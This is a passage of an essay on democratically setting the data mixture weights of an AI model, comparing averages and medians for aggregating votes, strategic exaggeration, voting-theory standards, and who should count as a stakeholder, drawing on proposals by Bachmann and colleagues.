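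The rule for combining people's preferences affects the resulting weights. Suppose 60 people want text about religion to have a weight of 2%, and 40 people want 10%. The average is 5.2%. If the 40 exaggerate and ask for 20%, the average rises to 9.2%, close to the 10% they wanted. The median is 2% in both cases, which removes the incentive to exaggerate but also means the 40 have no effect on the result. Bachmann and colleagues suggest medians for setting numerical thresholds, such as the level of bias at which a system is unacceptable, because medians limit strategic voting.

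They also propose testing AI systems against standards from voting theory, such as the standard that nobody should get a worse result by taking part than by abstaining. Votes on mixture weights could easily fail this standard. A small group might vote for much more of its own text and get a model that overfits the few pages available and writes the group's language less well.

That example points to a problem with asking people about data at all, because voters may know what they want from a model without knowing which mixture would produce it. Someone who wants better medical advice cannot be expected to know whether it takes more journal articles or more patient forums. Bachmann and colleagues suggest deliberation, or having organisations with technical expertise represent people. It might be simpler to let people vote on how a model should answer certain questions, or on how much capability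 to trade for representation, and then use proxy models to search for suitable weights.

Either kind of vote requires a decision about who can vote. Bachmann and colleagues do not specify who the stakeholders are, and they doubt that everyone should count equally, since a system may affect some people much more than others. They suggest settling such questions democratically too, for instance through a council advised by experts. For a model with users in most countries, someone would first have to decide how many council seats each country gets.
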